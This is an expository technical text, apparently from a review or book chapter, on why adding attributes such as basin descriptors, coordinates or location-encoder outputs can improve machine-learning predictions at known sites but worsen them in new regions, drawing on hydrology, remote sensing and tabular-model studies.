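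Clustering can also make a useless attribute look useful. Suppose that a₂ has no effect, that r is constant within each of the 50 groups, and that we test the model on an eleventh basin from one of those groups. Adding a₂ changes the expected squared error by (1 − 11 × 0.5)/500 = −0.009, a small improvement, because the estimated coefficient partly fits deviations that the test basin shares with the rest of its group. In the new region, whose basins have no connection to those groups, the same coefficient increases the expected squared error by 19.5 × 5.5/500, or about 0.21. Adding a₂ would therefore slightly reduce the error in a random hold-out test but increase it in a region hold-out test.

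### Inputs that carry no information

The most direct way to measure this damage is to give a model inputs that are known to be useless. Qu and colleagues replaced the attributes of the CAMELS river basins with 64 random numbers per basin. An LSTM given these numbers did about as well as one given real descriptions on basins it had trained on, but its median NSE on randomly held-out basins was only 0.137, compared with 0.612 when the 64 numbers were derived from satellite images. The LSTM evidently did not learn to ignore the random numbers, despite training on more than 500 basins. If it had, it would have relied on the weather alone, and the weather-only network of Yu and colleagues had a median NSE of 0.568 even in held-out regions, although on an easier selection of catchments.

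Newer models for tables are often much better at this. A *tabular foundation model* trains once on a very large number of tables, many of them synthetic. It then receives a new table with some of the answers filled in and predicts the rest without further training. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) tested one such model, TabPFN, on yes-or-no questions with 1,500 training rows and two informative columns. Its accuracy stayed high when they added random columns to bring the total to 512. It also stayed high when up to 128 of the columns were distorted copies of the informative ones, although the model then based its answers partly on the copies.

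Some models of this kind are less robust. Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, added seven useless columns for every original column in 42 real datasets. The median loss in R², the share of the target's variance that a model explains, was 0.0014 for TabPFN v2 and 0.0017 for TabPFN v3, but 0.071 for TabDPT. In their synthetic data, TabDPT lost most when there were few rows. TabICL v2 held up well overall but lost noticeably in the smallest tables, which had 200 training rows.

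The design of the model accounts for part of the difference. TabDPT merges each row into a single unit, whereas TabPFN v2 keeps the columns separate for longer. Zhao and colleagues trained small models of both designs on identical tasks. The design that merges rows had a much larger error relative to the best possible prediction when only one column in ten mattered, but the two designs were almost equal when all ten mattered. Prior training probably matters too, because TabDPT and TabPFN v2 were trained on many tables with useless columns, while an LSTM trained from scratch must learn which attributes are useless from the basins alone.

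These results are reassuring for a table with many independent rows and new cases similar to the old ones, but that reassurance doesn't extend to places with long records. In *When Repeated Measurements Hurt Tabular Foundation Models*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026) varied the number of readings per site separately from the number of sites. In their standard test, with one input and twelve sites, going from one reading per site to 64 improved all six models' predictions at the measured sites in all 120 runs, but worsened predictions midway between sites in 16 to 91 of the runs, depending on the model.

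More sites reduced the harm. On one simple curve, the extra readings hurt TabPFN-v3 in 16 of 20 runs with 12 sites and in none with 96. With eight to eleven inputs, however, the extra readings still hurt the six models in 35% to 74% of runs with 96 sites.

Useless columns made the problem worse for several models. In a task where only two inputs mattered, TabPFN-v3's error was 1.6 times as high with 64 readings per site as with one. This ratio rose to 3.1 when Liu and colleagues added three useless columns and was 3.15 with eight. The newer TabPFN-v3.5 showed almost no such effect.

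One cause is that TabPFN-v3 adjusts its calculations to the number of rows, so it treats repeated readings like new sites. Setting the row count back to the number of sites, with the data unchanged, reduced the ratio from 3.15 to 1.15. This result does not carry over directly to streamflow, because an LSTM has no such row count and a river's daily records come with different weather each day. For tables with repeated readings, a simple remedy is to average the readings so that each site has one row. This gave a lower median error than 64 separate rows in 11 of 12 comparisons.

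## Attributes that serve as labels for individual places

When Qu and colleagues gave an LSTM random numbers in place of basin attributes, it performed about as well as with real attributes at the basins it had trained on, but very badly at new ones. Random numbers carry no information about a basin, but because they differ from basin to basin, a model can use them as labels and store under each label how that basin behaved during training. That can be enough to perform well at known basins. A model can also use real attributes as labels in this way.

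### How a description becomes a label

A few attributes can be enough to tell every place apart. The 531 CAMELS basins form 140,715 pairs. If the attributes were independent and each was sorted into ten equally common classes, three attributes would leave about 141 pairs of basins with identical descriptions. Six would leave an expected 0.14 pairs, so every basin would probably have a unique description. Real attributes are correlated, so more would be needed, but models receive unrounded values, and even a single attribute such as mean elevation may differ between all basins.

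Let f(x, a) be a model's prediction from weather x and attributes a. Training looks for the f that minimises

Σᵢ Σₜ (yᵢ[t] − f(xᵢ[t], aᵢ))²

where i runs over places and t over days. If no two places have the same aᵢ, a flexible enough f can follow one rule at a₁, an unrelated rule at a₂, and so on. The lowest training error it can reach is therefore that of a separate model for each place. That minimum is the same whether the aᵢ are soil depths or lottery numbers.

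An LSTM can move some way towards this extreme. Its three gates and new memory content have 256 cells each, so the attributes shift 1,024 set points, each by a different weighted sum. Because σ is nearly flat at both ends, a cell can keep its contents for some combinations of attributes and lose them for others, and many cells together can single out small groups of basins. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, does this more directly, because each tree splits the data at thresholds, such as an elevation above 300 metres, until few training examples remain in each branch.

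What happens at a new place depends on how the model fills the gaps between labels. Suppose that places differ in one respect, such as the share of rain that reaches the river, and that this share has variance V. A model without attributes predicts the average share, and its expected squared error at a new place is about V. A model that copies the share of the training place with the most similar attributes has an expected squared error of

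2V(1 − c)

where c is the correlation between a new place and its closest match. With c = 0.9, the error is only 0.2V. With c = 0.3, it is 1.4V, and copying does more harm than having no attributes at all. The two models break even at c = 0.5. For random labels c is 0 and the error is 2V. Averaging over k unrelated matches would reduce it to V(1 + 1/k), which is still never better than ignoring the labels.

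In a random hold-out test, the closest match is often a neighbouring basin, so c is high, but in a new region it may be a basin a thousand kilometres away that happens to have a similar slope and forest fraction.

### Codes without physical meaning

*Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information* (Shalev, El-Yaniv and colleagues, 2019) replaced the 27 attributes with a code of 20 numbers for each of 528 CAMELS basins. These numbers were learned along with the network's weights, so they contained no measurements of the land. The median NSE at known basins was 0.73, the same as Kratzert and colleagues had achieved with the attributes, and higher than the 0.59 for weather alone. Using both the code and the attributes also gave a median of 0.73.

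Shalev and colleagues suggest that nine years of daily weather and flow data are enough for a network to infer whatever the attributes would have added. They wanted to avoid relying on attributes because many developing countries lack reliable ones. But a basin without flow measurements has no code, so the method cannot be used there.

A learned code may contain real hydrological information, because training fits it to the flow record, but random numbers can't. Li, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022), in *Regionalization in a global hydrologic deep learning model*, assigned each basin a vector of random values and reported robust performance at basins with flow records. Good predictions at known basins evidently don't require meaningful attributes. A network may still use the meaning of real attributes when it has them, and testing whether it does requires new basins.

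### The 108 German wells

Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda (2024), in *On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models*, made the comparison at both known and new places, using weekly groundwater levels from 108 wells in Germany. ("Entity-aware" is a common name for models that receive fixed information about each place.) An LSTM read the past 52 weeks of weather, while a separate branch of the network processed one of several sets of fixed inputs:

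- 18 environmental attributes covering rock, soil, terrain, land cover and climate
- nine summaries of the well's own past water levels
- nine or 18 random integers from 0 to 9
- nothing

For the test on new wells, the researchers held out a random tenth of the wells at a time. They trained every version with ten random seeds.

The scores they first published for new wells were wrong, because a line of code had paired the fixed inputs with the wrong wells. Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda (2025), in *Corrigendum to “On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models”*, give these corrected mean NSE scores:

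| Fixed inputs | Known wells | New wells | Middle 80% of training runs, new wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 environmental attributes | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| 18 random integers | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.61 to 0.74 |
| 9 random integers | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.58 to 0.72 |
| 9 summaries of past levels | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| None | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 to 0.75 |

Models given random integers as fixed inputs did as well at the training wells as models given environmental attributes, and both did much better than a model with no fixed inputs. Both did worse than that model at new wells. One well shows how this happens. When it was in the training set, every model with fixed inputs scored above 0.8 there, while the model without them scored only 0.17, because the well responds to weather in an unusual way. When the researchers left the well out of training, all the models made similar predictions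 for it.

The variation between training runs is also consistent with the model using attributes as labels for individual places. Training determines how the model responds to labels it has seen but not to values between them, so each run may respond to those values differently. With environmental attributes, the middle 80% of runs spanned 0.04 at known wells but 0.13 at new ones. Without fixed inputs, the span was about the same at known and new wells.

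Given this variation, the difference between 0.71 and 0.73 is only weak evidence that the environmental attributes did harm at new wells, though the experiment gives good reason to think they didn't help. They may have contained a little useful information, since the model scored 0.02 higher with them than with the same number of random integers. When the coding error gave it attributes from the wrong wells, it had scored 0.675, about 0.04 lower than with the right ones.

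In 2024, the researchers concluded that the network used every kind of fixed input only as an identifier. The corrected score for the summaries of past levels contradicts this. It rose from 0.69 to 0.80, almost as high as at known wells, so the same network could generalise from nine numbers that described the wells' behaviour well. Heudorfer and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but point out that such summaries exist only where someone has already measured the groundwater. Since the network could generalise from the summaries, the problem with the environmental attributes was at least partly the attributes themselves. Maps of soil and rock are a poor guide to how water moves underground, and about a hundred wells provide few examples for learning the connection.

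### The same test on 531 river basins

Rivers should be an easier case, because the land surface is easier to describe and the CAMELS dataset is larger. In *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?*, Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz (2025) trained standard LSTMs on 531 basins with three input sets. All three contained 15 forcings (five weather variables from each of three datasets). The first set added the usual 27 physical attributes, the second added 30 weather summaries (the mean and standard deviation of each forcing), and the third added nothing. To test on new basins, they held out a random fifth of the basins at a time.

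At known basins, the network with physical attributes performed as well as the best published model, whose median NSE was 0.797 when the researchers recalculated it in the same way. At new basins, all three networks scored between 0.639 and 0.690. The network with physical attributes scored highest in both tests, followed closely by the one with weather summaries, and the network without attributes scored lowest. The network without attributes performed about as well at new basins as at known ones. The attributes raised the score by roughly 0.15 at known basins and by at most 0.05 at new ones.

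Heudorfer and colleagues infer that, at known basins, the network uses attributes mostly to identify single basins or groups of basins. They take the small advantage that remained at new basins as evidence of some real generalisation. The drop in score at new basins would not by itself prove that the network uses attributes as identifiers, because a network trained on a river's own flow record can learn things about that river that no attribute describes. We would therefore expect a lower score at new basins even if the network used every attribute correctly.

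The success of the weather summaries also has two possible explanations. They contain no information about soil or rock, yet worked about as well as the physical attributes, which could mean that any set of distinct numbers would work. But climate strongly affects rivers, and an LSTM that receives one year of data at a time can't calculate a long-term average. The summaries also share a good deal of information with the attributes for topography, vegetation and climate, so the two input sets may have done equally well because they gave the network much the same information.

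Another experiment tested more directly whether the network had learned how an attribute affects flow. The researchers chose 63 basins where felling trees would very probably increase the flow, since trees return much of the rain to the air. Without retraining the network, they halved each basin's forest fraction and reduced two measures of leaf cover by 18%. Predicted flow rose by 6.9% overall, but only two of the five training runs showed a statistically significant increase. Predicted flow fell in 43% of the basins, whereas a large review of field experiments that they cite reports that nobody has ever observed flow fall after forest loss.

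We would expect roughly this result if the attributes were labels, because the altered description belongs to no real basin and the network's response to it would be partly accidental. But the network could also have learned a misleading pattern across basins. In the United States, basins with little forest tend to be dry, so the network may have learned to associate less forest with less flow. Whichever explanation is right, the experiment shows that the network doesn't reliably predict the effect of felling trees. Researchers can routinely check other models with similar tests.

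Despite these findings, Heudorfer and colleagues advise practitioners to keep using the full set of attributes for now, because it scored best at both known and new basins. They see no reason why a smaller set should do better, since redundant inputs do not in principle hinder a neural network. This advice is sound for an unmeasured basin surrounded by measured ones, but it doesn't carry over to a whole region without measurements, because most of the held-out basins had neighbours in the training data. In the Southwest, where Feng and colleagues removed those neighbours, models given five attributes and models given none both did better than models given the full set.

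### Latitude and longitude

Coordinates work especially well as labels because two numbers identify any spot on Earth, and places with similar coordinates are always close together. In *Importance of spatial predictor variable selection in machine learning applications*, Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of giving coordinates to random forests. Their study area was a forest and its surroundings near Marburg in Germany, measuring about 3 by 2.5 kilometres.

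In the main task, a random forest assigned each square metre of an aerial photograph to one of ten classes, such as beech, grassland, road or water. Its 16 inputs included colours, texture measures, elevation, slope, latitude and longitude. The roughly 185,000 training pixels came from only 364 hand-drawn patches, and pixels within a patch are nearly alike. The researchers tested the model first on random pixels and then on whole blocks of the map (20 in total). They scored it using kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

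| Inputs | Kappa, random pixels | Kappa, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | above 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Latitude, longitude, elevation and aspect | above 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Colours, texture and slope | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The second input set came from an automatic search that added one input at a time and kept those that improved the score on random pixels. The search discarded every colour in the photograph. The model had learned where the patches were, so it was nearly perfect on random pixels but hardly better than chance in a new block. When the same search used scores from held-out blocks, it dropped the coordinates and elevation.

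The fault was visible in the maps, where the model with all 16 inputs drew a straight border between beech forest and grassland that does not appear in the photograph. It did this because a decision tree can use longitude only by splitting the area along a north–south line. The model also placed a round patch of Douglas fir on the highest ground and labelled low-lying fields as water. The straight lines disappeared when coordinates and elevation were left out.

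Yet these two models had almost the same kappa in the held-out blocks, at 0.55 and 0.56. The test covered only the hand-drawn patches, so it missed errors elsewhere on the map. A second task, predicting the density of leaves from satellite images, gave a similar but weaker result. Removing the location inputs reduced the typical error in held-out clusters from 1.25 to 1.20, compared with an average training value of 4.2. Meyer and colleagues limit their warning to strongly clustered training data like these.

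Coordinates can also make a model generalise worse at the scale of a whole country. Karimzadeh, Wang and Crooks (2025), in *Performance and Generalizability Impacts of Incorporating Geolocation into Deep Learning*, predicted daily fine-particle air pollution in the United States from weather, smoke and satellite data. Adding latitude and longitude improved predictions at randomly held-out monitoring stations. The researchers then divided the country into a checkerboard, trained on the squares of one colour and tested on the other. With squares 8 or 16 degrees wide, the models with coordinates did considerably worse than the model without location input.

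### Learned location encoders

A *location encoder* is a neural network that turns latitude and longitude into a longer list of numbers. Its developers train it in advance on worldwide data, for example to make the numbers for a location match photographs taken there. Other models can then use these numbers as input attributes. The hope is that this will raise c in the formula above, because two distant places that look alike should receive similar numbers.

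The hope is partly justified. Karimzadeh and colleagues also tested GeoCLIP, an encoder trained on 1.2 million Flickr photographs. It helped more than plain coordinates at random stations and gave the best results with squares of 8 degrees. With squares of 16 degrees, the model without location input did best overall, with GeoCLIP close behind.

Corley, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *MIND the Gap*. They collected 78 targets, including income, health, temperature and land cover, and fitted linear models to the output of each encoder. They compared random hold-out with tests on blocks of increasing size, the largest spanning 40 degrees, or about 4,400 kilometres, from north to south. The table gives the average R² for some of the methods. MIND is the researchers' own encoder, trained to reproduce the output of four existing models.

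| Method | Random | 2° blocks | 10° blocks | 40° blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nearby measurements | 0.675 | 0.435 | 0.187 | −0.053 |
| Plain coordinates | 0.137 | 0.089 | −0.088 | −0.423 |
| SatCLIP | 0.504 | 0.375 | 0.153 | −0.082 |
| GeoCLIP | 0.543 | 0.463 | 0.303 | 0.151 |
| MIND, first 64 numbers | 0.504 | 0.447 | 0.309 | 0.128 |
| MIND, all 3,072 numbers | 0.642 | 0.492 | 0.280 | 0.019 |
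| MIND, all numbers with penalty | 0.643 | 0.508 | 0.356 | 0.184 |

In the random test, no encoder beat a distance-weighted average of nearby measurements, which is less surprising given that 93% of the test points lay within 25 kilometres of a training point. With 40-degree blocks, eight of the ten existing encoders scored below zero, which is worse than predicting the mean. *CITYREP (2026)*, a benchmark for predictions within cities, likewise found that random tests overstate the performance of coordinate-based models most when the measurements are dense.

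The rows for MIND show the effect of adding inputs particularly clearly, because the 64 numbers are part of the 3,072. The extra numbers raised R² from 0.504 to 0.642 in the random test but lowered it from 0.128 to 0.019 with the largest blocks. Corley and colleagues found that two locations had to be about 790 kilometres apart for their first 64 numbers to differ by a set amount, but only 200 kilometres apart for the full list to differ by that amount. Numbers that change over shorter distances are better labels for individual places but are less useful for predicting distant ones.

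Removing the extra numbers was not the best remedy. The last row of the table keeps them all but adds a penalty to the linear fit:

α Σ γ^c(i) βᵢ²

Here βᵢ is the weight on number i, and c(i) is 0 for the first 64 numbers, 1 for the next 64 and so on. If γ is greater than 1, the model gives a large weight to a fine-scale number only when this improves the fit a lot. The penalty raised R² in every block test without lowering it in the random test. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers, so it depended on penalising the fine-scale numbers in particular. The researchers tuned α and γ on held-out blocks within the training data, so choosing them still requires measurements from several regions.

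Tests on whole continents have had mixed results. *SatCLIP (2023)* tested a new encoder, trained on satellite images, on continents missing from the later training data. Its coarser version won eight comparisons and its finer version five, which agrees with the results for MIND. Several older encoders did significantly worse than plain latitude and longitude. However, *Do Satellites See Commuters? (2026)* found that SatCLIP transferred well to the United Kingdom from another continent. It scored 0.513 without local census data, almost the same as the 0.515 scored by AlphaEarth, a model that uses several kinds of satellite measurement. Two other models, RemoteCLIP and DINOv3, scored only 0.388 and 0.330.

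These continents were new only to the final model. The encoders had trained on images or other data from all over the world, including the test regions, so their numbers for a new continent were not arbitrary labels. The final model was trained without any measurements of the target there, and its predictions still relied on the assumption that places with similar numbers have similar incomes, crops or commuting patterns.

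## Attributes whose relation to the target changes between regions

An attribute can mislead a model if its effect is different in the new region, even when the attribute isn't serving as a label and the model has estimated its effect in the training regions perfectly. This can happen when the attribute was informative in the training regions only because it was linked to something nobody measured.

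### Attributes that stand in for an unmeasured cause

Much of a river's flow in the dry season, for example, may come from groundwater. Few places have wells that measure groundwater depth, so a model may use vegetation density instead, which satellites record everywhere. In a dry region, plants grow best where their roots can reach groundwater. Green basins there tend to have shallow groundwater and rivers that keep flowing, so a model trained there learns that more vegetation means more flow.

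A model trained in a dry region may learn that plants are more productive where groundwater is shallow, and this rule can be wrong in a humid region. *Global distribution of groundwater-vegetation spatial covariation* (Koirala, Jung and colleagues, 2017) compared maps of plant productivity and groundwater depth within 11,134 river basins worldwide, allowing for differences in rainfall, radiation, elevation, soil porosity and leaf area. In about 36% of the world's vegetated area, mainly in dry climates, plants were more productive where the groundwater was shallower. In another 36%, mainly in humid climates, they were more productive where it was deeper. Nearly 30% showed no significant link.

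The likely reason is that cause and effect are reversed between dry and humid areas. In dry areas groundwater supplies plants with water, whereas in humid areas forests take up so much water that less of it reaches the groundwater. Very shallow groundwater can also hold plants back. Roebroek, Melsen and colleagues contrast oases, where groundwater helps plants grow, with swamps, where it blocks their roots. Both maps that Koirala and colleagues used came partly from models, so the percentages are approximate, but a second groundwater map gave a similar pattern.

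This also happens with data about people. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a model trained in West Virginia without information on education and then applied in Maryland. People who look alike on the remaining inputs may differ in education between the two states, so the same inputs are associated with different outcomes. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes such changes as prevalent in tabular data, where important variables are often missing. They are less of a problem in image recognition, because people label similar images consistently.

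The relation between an attribute and the target can change between regions even when the underlying process stays the same. Let u be an unmeasured cause and β its effect on the target. Suppose that u rises on average by s for each unit of an attribute, and that the attribute has no effect of its own. The model will then give the attribute a coefficient of βs. In a region where u rises by s′ per unit, the correct coefficient is βs′. For example, groundwater may feed rivers in the same way in both regions, so that β is the same, but the relation the model can observe still changes if s′ differs from s.

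### How large a change makes an attribute harmful

In the earlier example with two attributes, r was the part of a₂ that a₁ does not predict, and θ₂ was its effect on the target. Let that effect be θ₂′ in the new region, and leave everything else unchanged, including the combined coefficient of a₁. Suppose also that the training data are ample, so that the model knows its home coefficients exactly. If M is again the mean of r² in the new region, the added squared errors there are

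with a₂: M · (θ₂ − θ₂′)²

without a₂: M · θ₂′²

Subtracting the second line from the first gives M · θ₂(θ₂ − 2θ₂′). For a positive θ₂, adding a₂ therefore increases the error exactly when θ₂′ is less than half of θ₂. The table gives the errors for θ₂ = 0.5 and M = 1.

| Effect in the new region, θ₂′ | Added error with a₂ | Added error without a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
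| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

An attribute can therefore lose almost half its effect and still be worth including. If the effect falls to 0.1, including a₂ adds sixteen times as much error as leaving it out, even though the effect keeps the same sign. A reversal of sign, like the one between vegetation and groundwater, is much worse.

Training on more places from the home region hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.95 and a noise variance of 1, as before, estimating θ₂ from 500 places adds about 0.02 to the error of 0.16. Even an unlimited number of places would remove only the 0.02.

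Testing on home data can't reveal the danger either, because those data don't depend on θ₂′. With the earlier values of M (0.0975 at home and 1.9 in the new region), adding a₂ lowers the squared error by 0.024 at home but raises it by 0.29 in the new region.

### A linear model with a hidden variable

Xie and colleagues built a hidden variable into the linear model behind their proof that extra inputs can do harm. They call the extra inputs auxiliary information, by which they mean anything cheap to obtain for every example, such as climate data. If x is the main input (say, a satellite image), z the auxiliary information and y the target, their model is

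w = Bx

z = Aw + Cu

y = θ_w·w + θ_u·u + ε

Here w is a short list of features visible in the image, such as how green the land is. The hidden variable u affects both the target and the auxiliary information but is independent of the image, and ε is noise with variance σ².

Within the training regions, z helps because it contains information about u. A model given only x has to treat u as noise, so its expected squared error can't fall below σ² + σ_u², where σ_u² is the variance that u adds to the target. A model also given z can work out w from the image, subtract Aw from z and solve for u. Xie and colleagues prove that with high probability its error is at most σ²(1 + cd/n), where d is the number of inputs, n the number of training examples and c a constant. With enough examples, this is lower than σ² + σ_u², provided that u affects the target.

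For a new region, they let the distributions of x and u change but keep A, B, C and both θ fixed. The relation between z alone and the target can then change, but the relation between the target and all the inputs together can't. Their proof that z can do harm therefore concerns a covariate shift and doesn't use a changed relation like the one in the table above. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* likewise proves that models can pick up spurious features when only the distribution of the inputs is biased.

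In the appendix's example, the image is a single number x between −1 and 1, and u has two parts, drawn uniformly from a disc of radius 1. The auxiliary inputs are z₁ = x + u₁ and z₂ = u₂, and the target is y = x + u₁ + ε. So z₁ is useful and z₂ is irrelevant, like a₃ in the earlier example. In the new region, u₂ ranges from −R to R, and if R is large enough, the model that uses z does worse than one that uses only x.

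This matters only if the new region is extreme. For a noise variance of 1 and a large n, z does harm only if R exceeds roughly √n/2. This threshold is about 5 for 100 training examples and 50 for 10,000, whereas R is 1 in the training data. A changed relation, by contrast, can do harm while every attribute stays within its usual range, and more data don't protect against it. The threshold also assumes that u averages zero in both regions. If its average differed in the new region, predictions from the model without z would be consistently too high or too low, and including z could correct them.

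### Faces, cropland and land cover

Xie and colleagues tested auxiliary information on three tasks, each with training data from one setting and a test in another:

- **Faces:** the model judged from a photograph whether a celebrity was a man or a woman. The auxiliary information was seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether the person had a moustache or heavy make-up. The training photographs showed people without hats, and the outside test used people with hats.
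- **Cropland:** the model judged whether a satellite image showed mostly cropland. The auxiliary information was the image's coordinates and three vegetation measurements from the same satellite. The model trained on Iowa, Missouri and Illinois, and the outside test used Indiana and Kentucky.
- **Land cover:** the model sorted satellite records into six classes, such as savanna and cropland. The auxiliary information was soil type and monthly climate data, including temperature, rain and cloud cover. The outside test used Africa, from which the model had no labelled examples.

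The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five trials. The last three rows are remedies that use the same information differently.

| Use of the auxiliary information | Faces, home | Faces, hats | Cropland, home | Cropland, new states | Land cover, home | Land cover, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 72.6 | 94.5 | 90.3 | 75.9 | 58.3 |
| As inputs | 92.4 | 77.4 | 95.3 | 84.2 | 76.6 | 54.8 |
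| As outputs | 94.0 | 77.7 | 95.1 | 91.6 | 72.5 | 61.0 |
| In-N-Out | 93.4 | 79.4 | 95.5 | 91.9 | 77.4 | 61.5 |
| In-N-Out, repeated | 93.8 | 80.4 | 95.5 | 92.2 | 77.1 | 62.6 |

Using the auxiliary information as input raised accuracy in the training setting for all three tasks. Outside that setting, it raised accuracy on faces but lowered it by 6.1 points on cropland and 3.5 on land cover. The land cover scores in Africa have 90% intervals of about 2 points either way, which overlap slightly. If the trials were independent, the interval for the difference would be about 0.8 to 6.3 points, so the loss is probably real. But each task was tested in only one outside setting, and repeated trials there can't show how the result would vary between regions.

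The loss on cropland came mostly from the coordinates. When Xie and colleagues removed them and kept the vegetation measurements, accuracy was 1.5 points higher in the new states than with no auxiliary information, and about the same in the training region. The model seems to have used the coordinates as labels for places. Karimzadeh and colleagues offer a related explanation for their air-pollution results. They think coordinates can stand in for unmeasured local influences, and that what the model learns about those influences doesn't carry over to new places.

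Land cover is a better candidate for a changed relation, since the same temperature and rainfall might go with forest on one continent and savanna on another, depending on fire, grazing and farming. But in their conference slides, Xie and colleagues also mention unfamiliar climates, which would force the model to extrapolate. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The facial attributes were probably safe to add because their relation to the target is much the same with or without a hat. A moustache, for example, indicates a man in either case, so θ₂′ stays close to θ₂. Xie and colleagues also trained 100 models on this task, each with a random set of one to 15 auxiliary inputs. Models that were more accurate on people without hats also tended to be more accurate on people with hats, with a correlation of 0.72. Earlier research on standard image datasets found a similar relationship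 between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data.

A correlation of 0.72 means that home accuracy accounts for about half the variation in outside accuracy, so exceptions are possible. When 15 inputs were added one at a time, some additions raised accuracy at home but lowered it on people with hats, even where all 15 together improved both. For cropland and land cover, adding all the auxiliary inputs raised accuracy at home and lowered it outside. The result for faces therefore doesn't justify choosing attributes for a new region by their performance at home.

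### Predicting the auxiliary information instead of reading it

Xie and colleagues propose turning the auxiliary information, z, from an input into an output. The model first learns to predict z from x, using unlabelled examples from both the home region and the new one. Starting from those weights, it then learns to predict the target from x, using labelled examples from home. The finished model doesn't take z as an input, so a change in the relation between z and the target can't directly make its predictions worse.

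Predicting z helps the model learn w, because the image affects z only through w. For example, to predict climate from satellite images, a model has to recognise trees, grass, sand and water, which also help it identify land cover. In the linear model, the first stage recovers w exactly, given unlimited unlabelled data. The second stage then estimates only one coefficient for each feature in w, rather than one for each number in the image. Xie and colleagues prove that the expected error in a new region is never higher than that of the model without auxiliary information, however the distributions of x and u change. The proof assumes that the relation between w and the target stays the same across regions.

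In the experiments, this raised accuracy outside the training distribution by 5.0 points on faces, 1.3 on cropland and 2.7 on land cover, compared with the model without auxiliary information. But it lowered accuracy within the training distribution by 3.4 points on land cover. A model that doesn't take z as an input can't use it to infer u, even where z is reliable.

To recover that loss, Xie and colleagues combined both uses in an algorithm called In-N-Out:

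1. Train a model that reads z on the labelled home examples, and use it to predict the targets of many unlabelled home examples.
2. Train a second model to predict z from x on unlabelled examples from both regions.
3. Continue training the second model on the true labels and the predicted ones together.

The model that reads z is therefore used to predict only in the home region, where z is reliable. Its predictions are also less noisy than true labels. For a model without z, the true labels have a noise variance of σ² + σ_u², but the predicted labels avoid the part due to u because the model that produced them has already accounted for it. In the linear model, the ratio of In-N-Out's avoidable error to the simpler remedy's goes to zero as σ² does.

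In all three tasks, In-N-Out scored higher outside the training distribution than either simpler use of the auxiliary information. On land cover, it also had the best accuracy in the training regions among methods given 16,000 labelled examples, at 77.4%, while a model given 160,000 reached 80.5%. In the repeated version, the trained model labels all the unlabelled examples, including those from the new region, and then trains again. This raised accuracy in Africa to 62.6%, compared with 58.3% without auxiliary information and 54.8% with it as an input.

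The method needs inputs from the new region but no measurements of the target there. With equal numbers of unlabelled examples in the first stage, accuracy in Africa was 57.7% when they all came from the home region, 59.3% when they all came from Africa and 59.8% with a mixture. In the cropland task, where the new states border the old ones, the differences were not statistically significant.

The method suits satellite images, which contain a lot of information about climate and vegetation. It may suit river models less well, because their other inputs are mostly daily weather, which reveals little about the rock or the depth of the soil. A model learns nothing useful from being trained to predict an attribute that its other inputs can't predict.

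### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Extra inputs can also help in a new region. For *Using Multiple Input Modalities Can Improve Data-Efficiency and O.O.D. Generalization*, Rao and Rolf (2025) trained a model to map land cover in aerial photographs of Pittsburgh and tested it in Austin and Durham. Giving it map layers with features such as roads and water raised accuracy in the two unseen cities by 2.03%. Combining the layers by hand into a rough estimate of the land cover raised that accuracy by 4.12%. With more training data, the benefit of the combined layer almost disappeared in Pittsburgh but persisted in the other cities.

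A likely reason is that these layers have nearly the same meaning everywhere. A lake on the map is water in both Texas and Pennsylvania, whereas the same amount of rain may produce different vegetation in Africa and Europe. Even so, a road map on its own gave worse results than photographs alone. With 5% of the training data, adding all the raw layers raised the score in Pittsburgh from 0.54 to 0.55 but lowered it in Austin from 0.58 to 0.55. The combined layer raised it to 0.65 in both cities.

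Rao and Rolf also added the output of SatCLIP, the location encoder trained on satellite images, to a model that recognises land cover in several European countries. On areas held out from training, average precision rose from 69.5 to 70.3 when they kept the encoder fixed, but fell to 66.0 when they let it adapt to the task. The adapted encoder's outputs for different countries were further apart than before, and Rao and Rolf suspect overfitting to location. But average precision also fell, to 66.5, with a trainable extra input that contained no information about location, so most of the loss may have another cause.

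*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains why an attribute that stands in for a hidden cause can be valuable. In its simple simulation, the average of a hidden variable differs between environments, which here correspond to regions. The target rises with the input within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives the opposite direction. Adding an input that reflects the hidden variable corrects the direction and improves predictions in new environments. Reddy and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, such inputs make the relation between inputs and target vary less across environments but make the inputs themselves differ more, as the share of limestone did in the earlier example of two basins.

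This theory fits cases like education in West Virginia and Maryland, but the simulation assumes that the added input reflects the hidden variable in the same way everywhere. Vegetation doesn't reflect groundwater in the same way everywhere. Reddy and colleagues' evidence for hidden causes in real data is also weaker than it looks. For seven of eight datasets, they estimate that the relation changes by about 2, but the quantity they define can't exceed 1 bit for yes-or-no targets like theirs.

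A model might also learn that the relation depends on the region. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) studies models that take a description of the whole region as well as the inputs for each place. The description can be the distribution of the inputs in that region, which requires no measurements of the target. In the simulation by Reddy and colleagues, such summaries also recovered the right direction, though they helped less than an input that reflected the hidden variable. But a model trained on six regions has only six examples of how the relation varies between regions, however many places each region contains.

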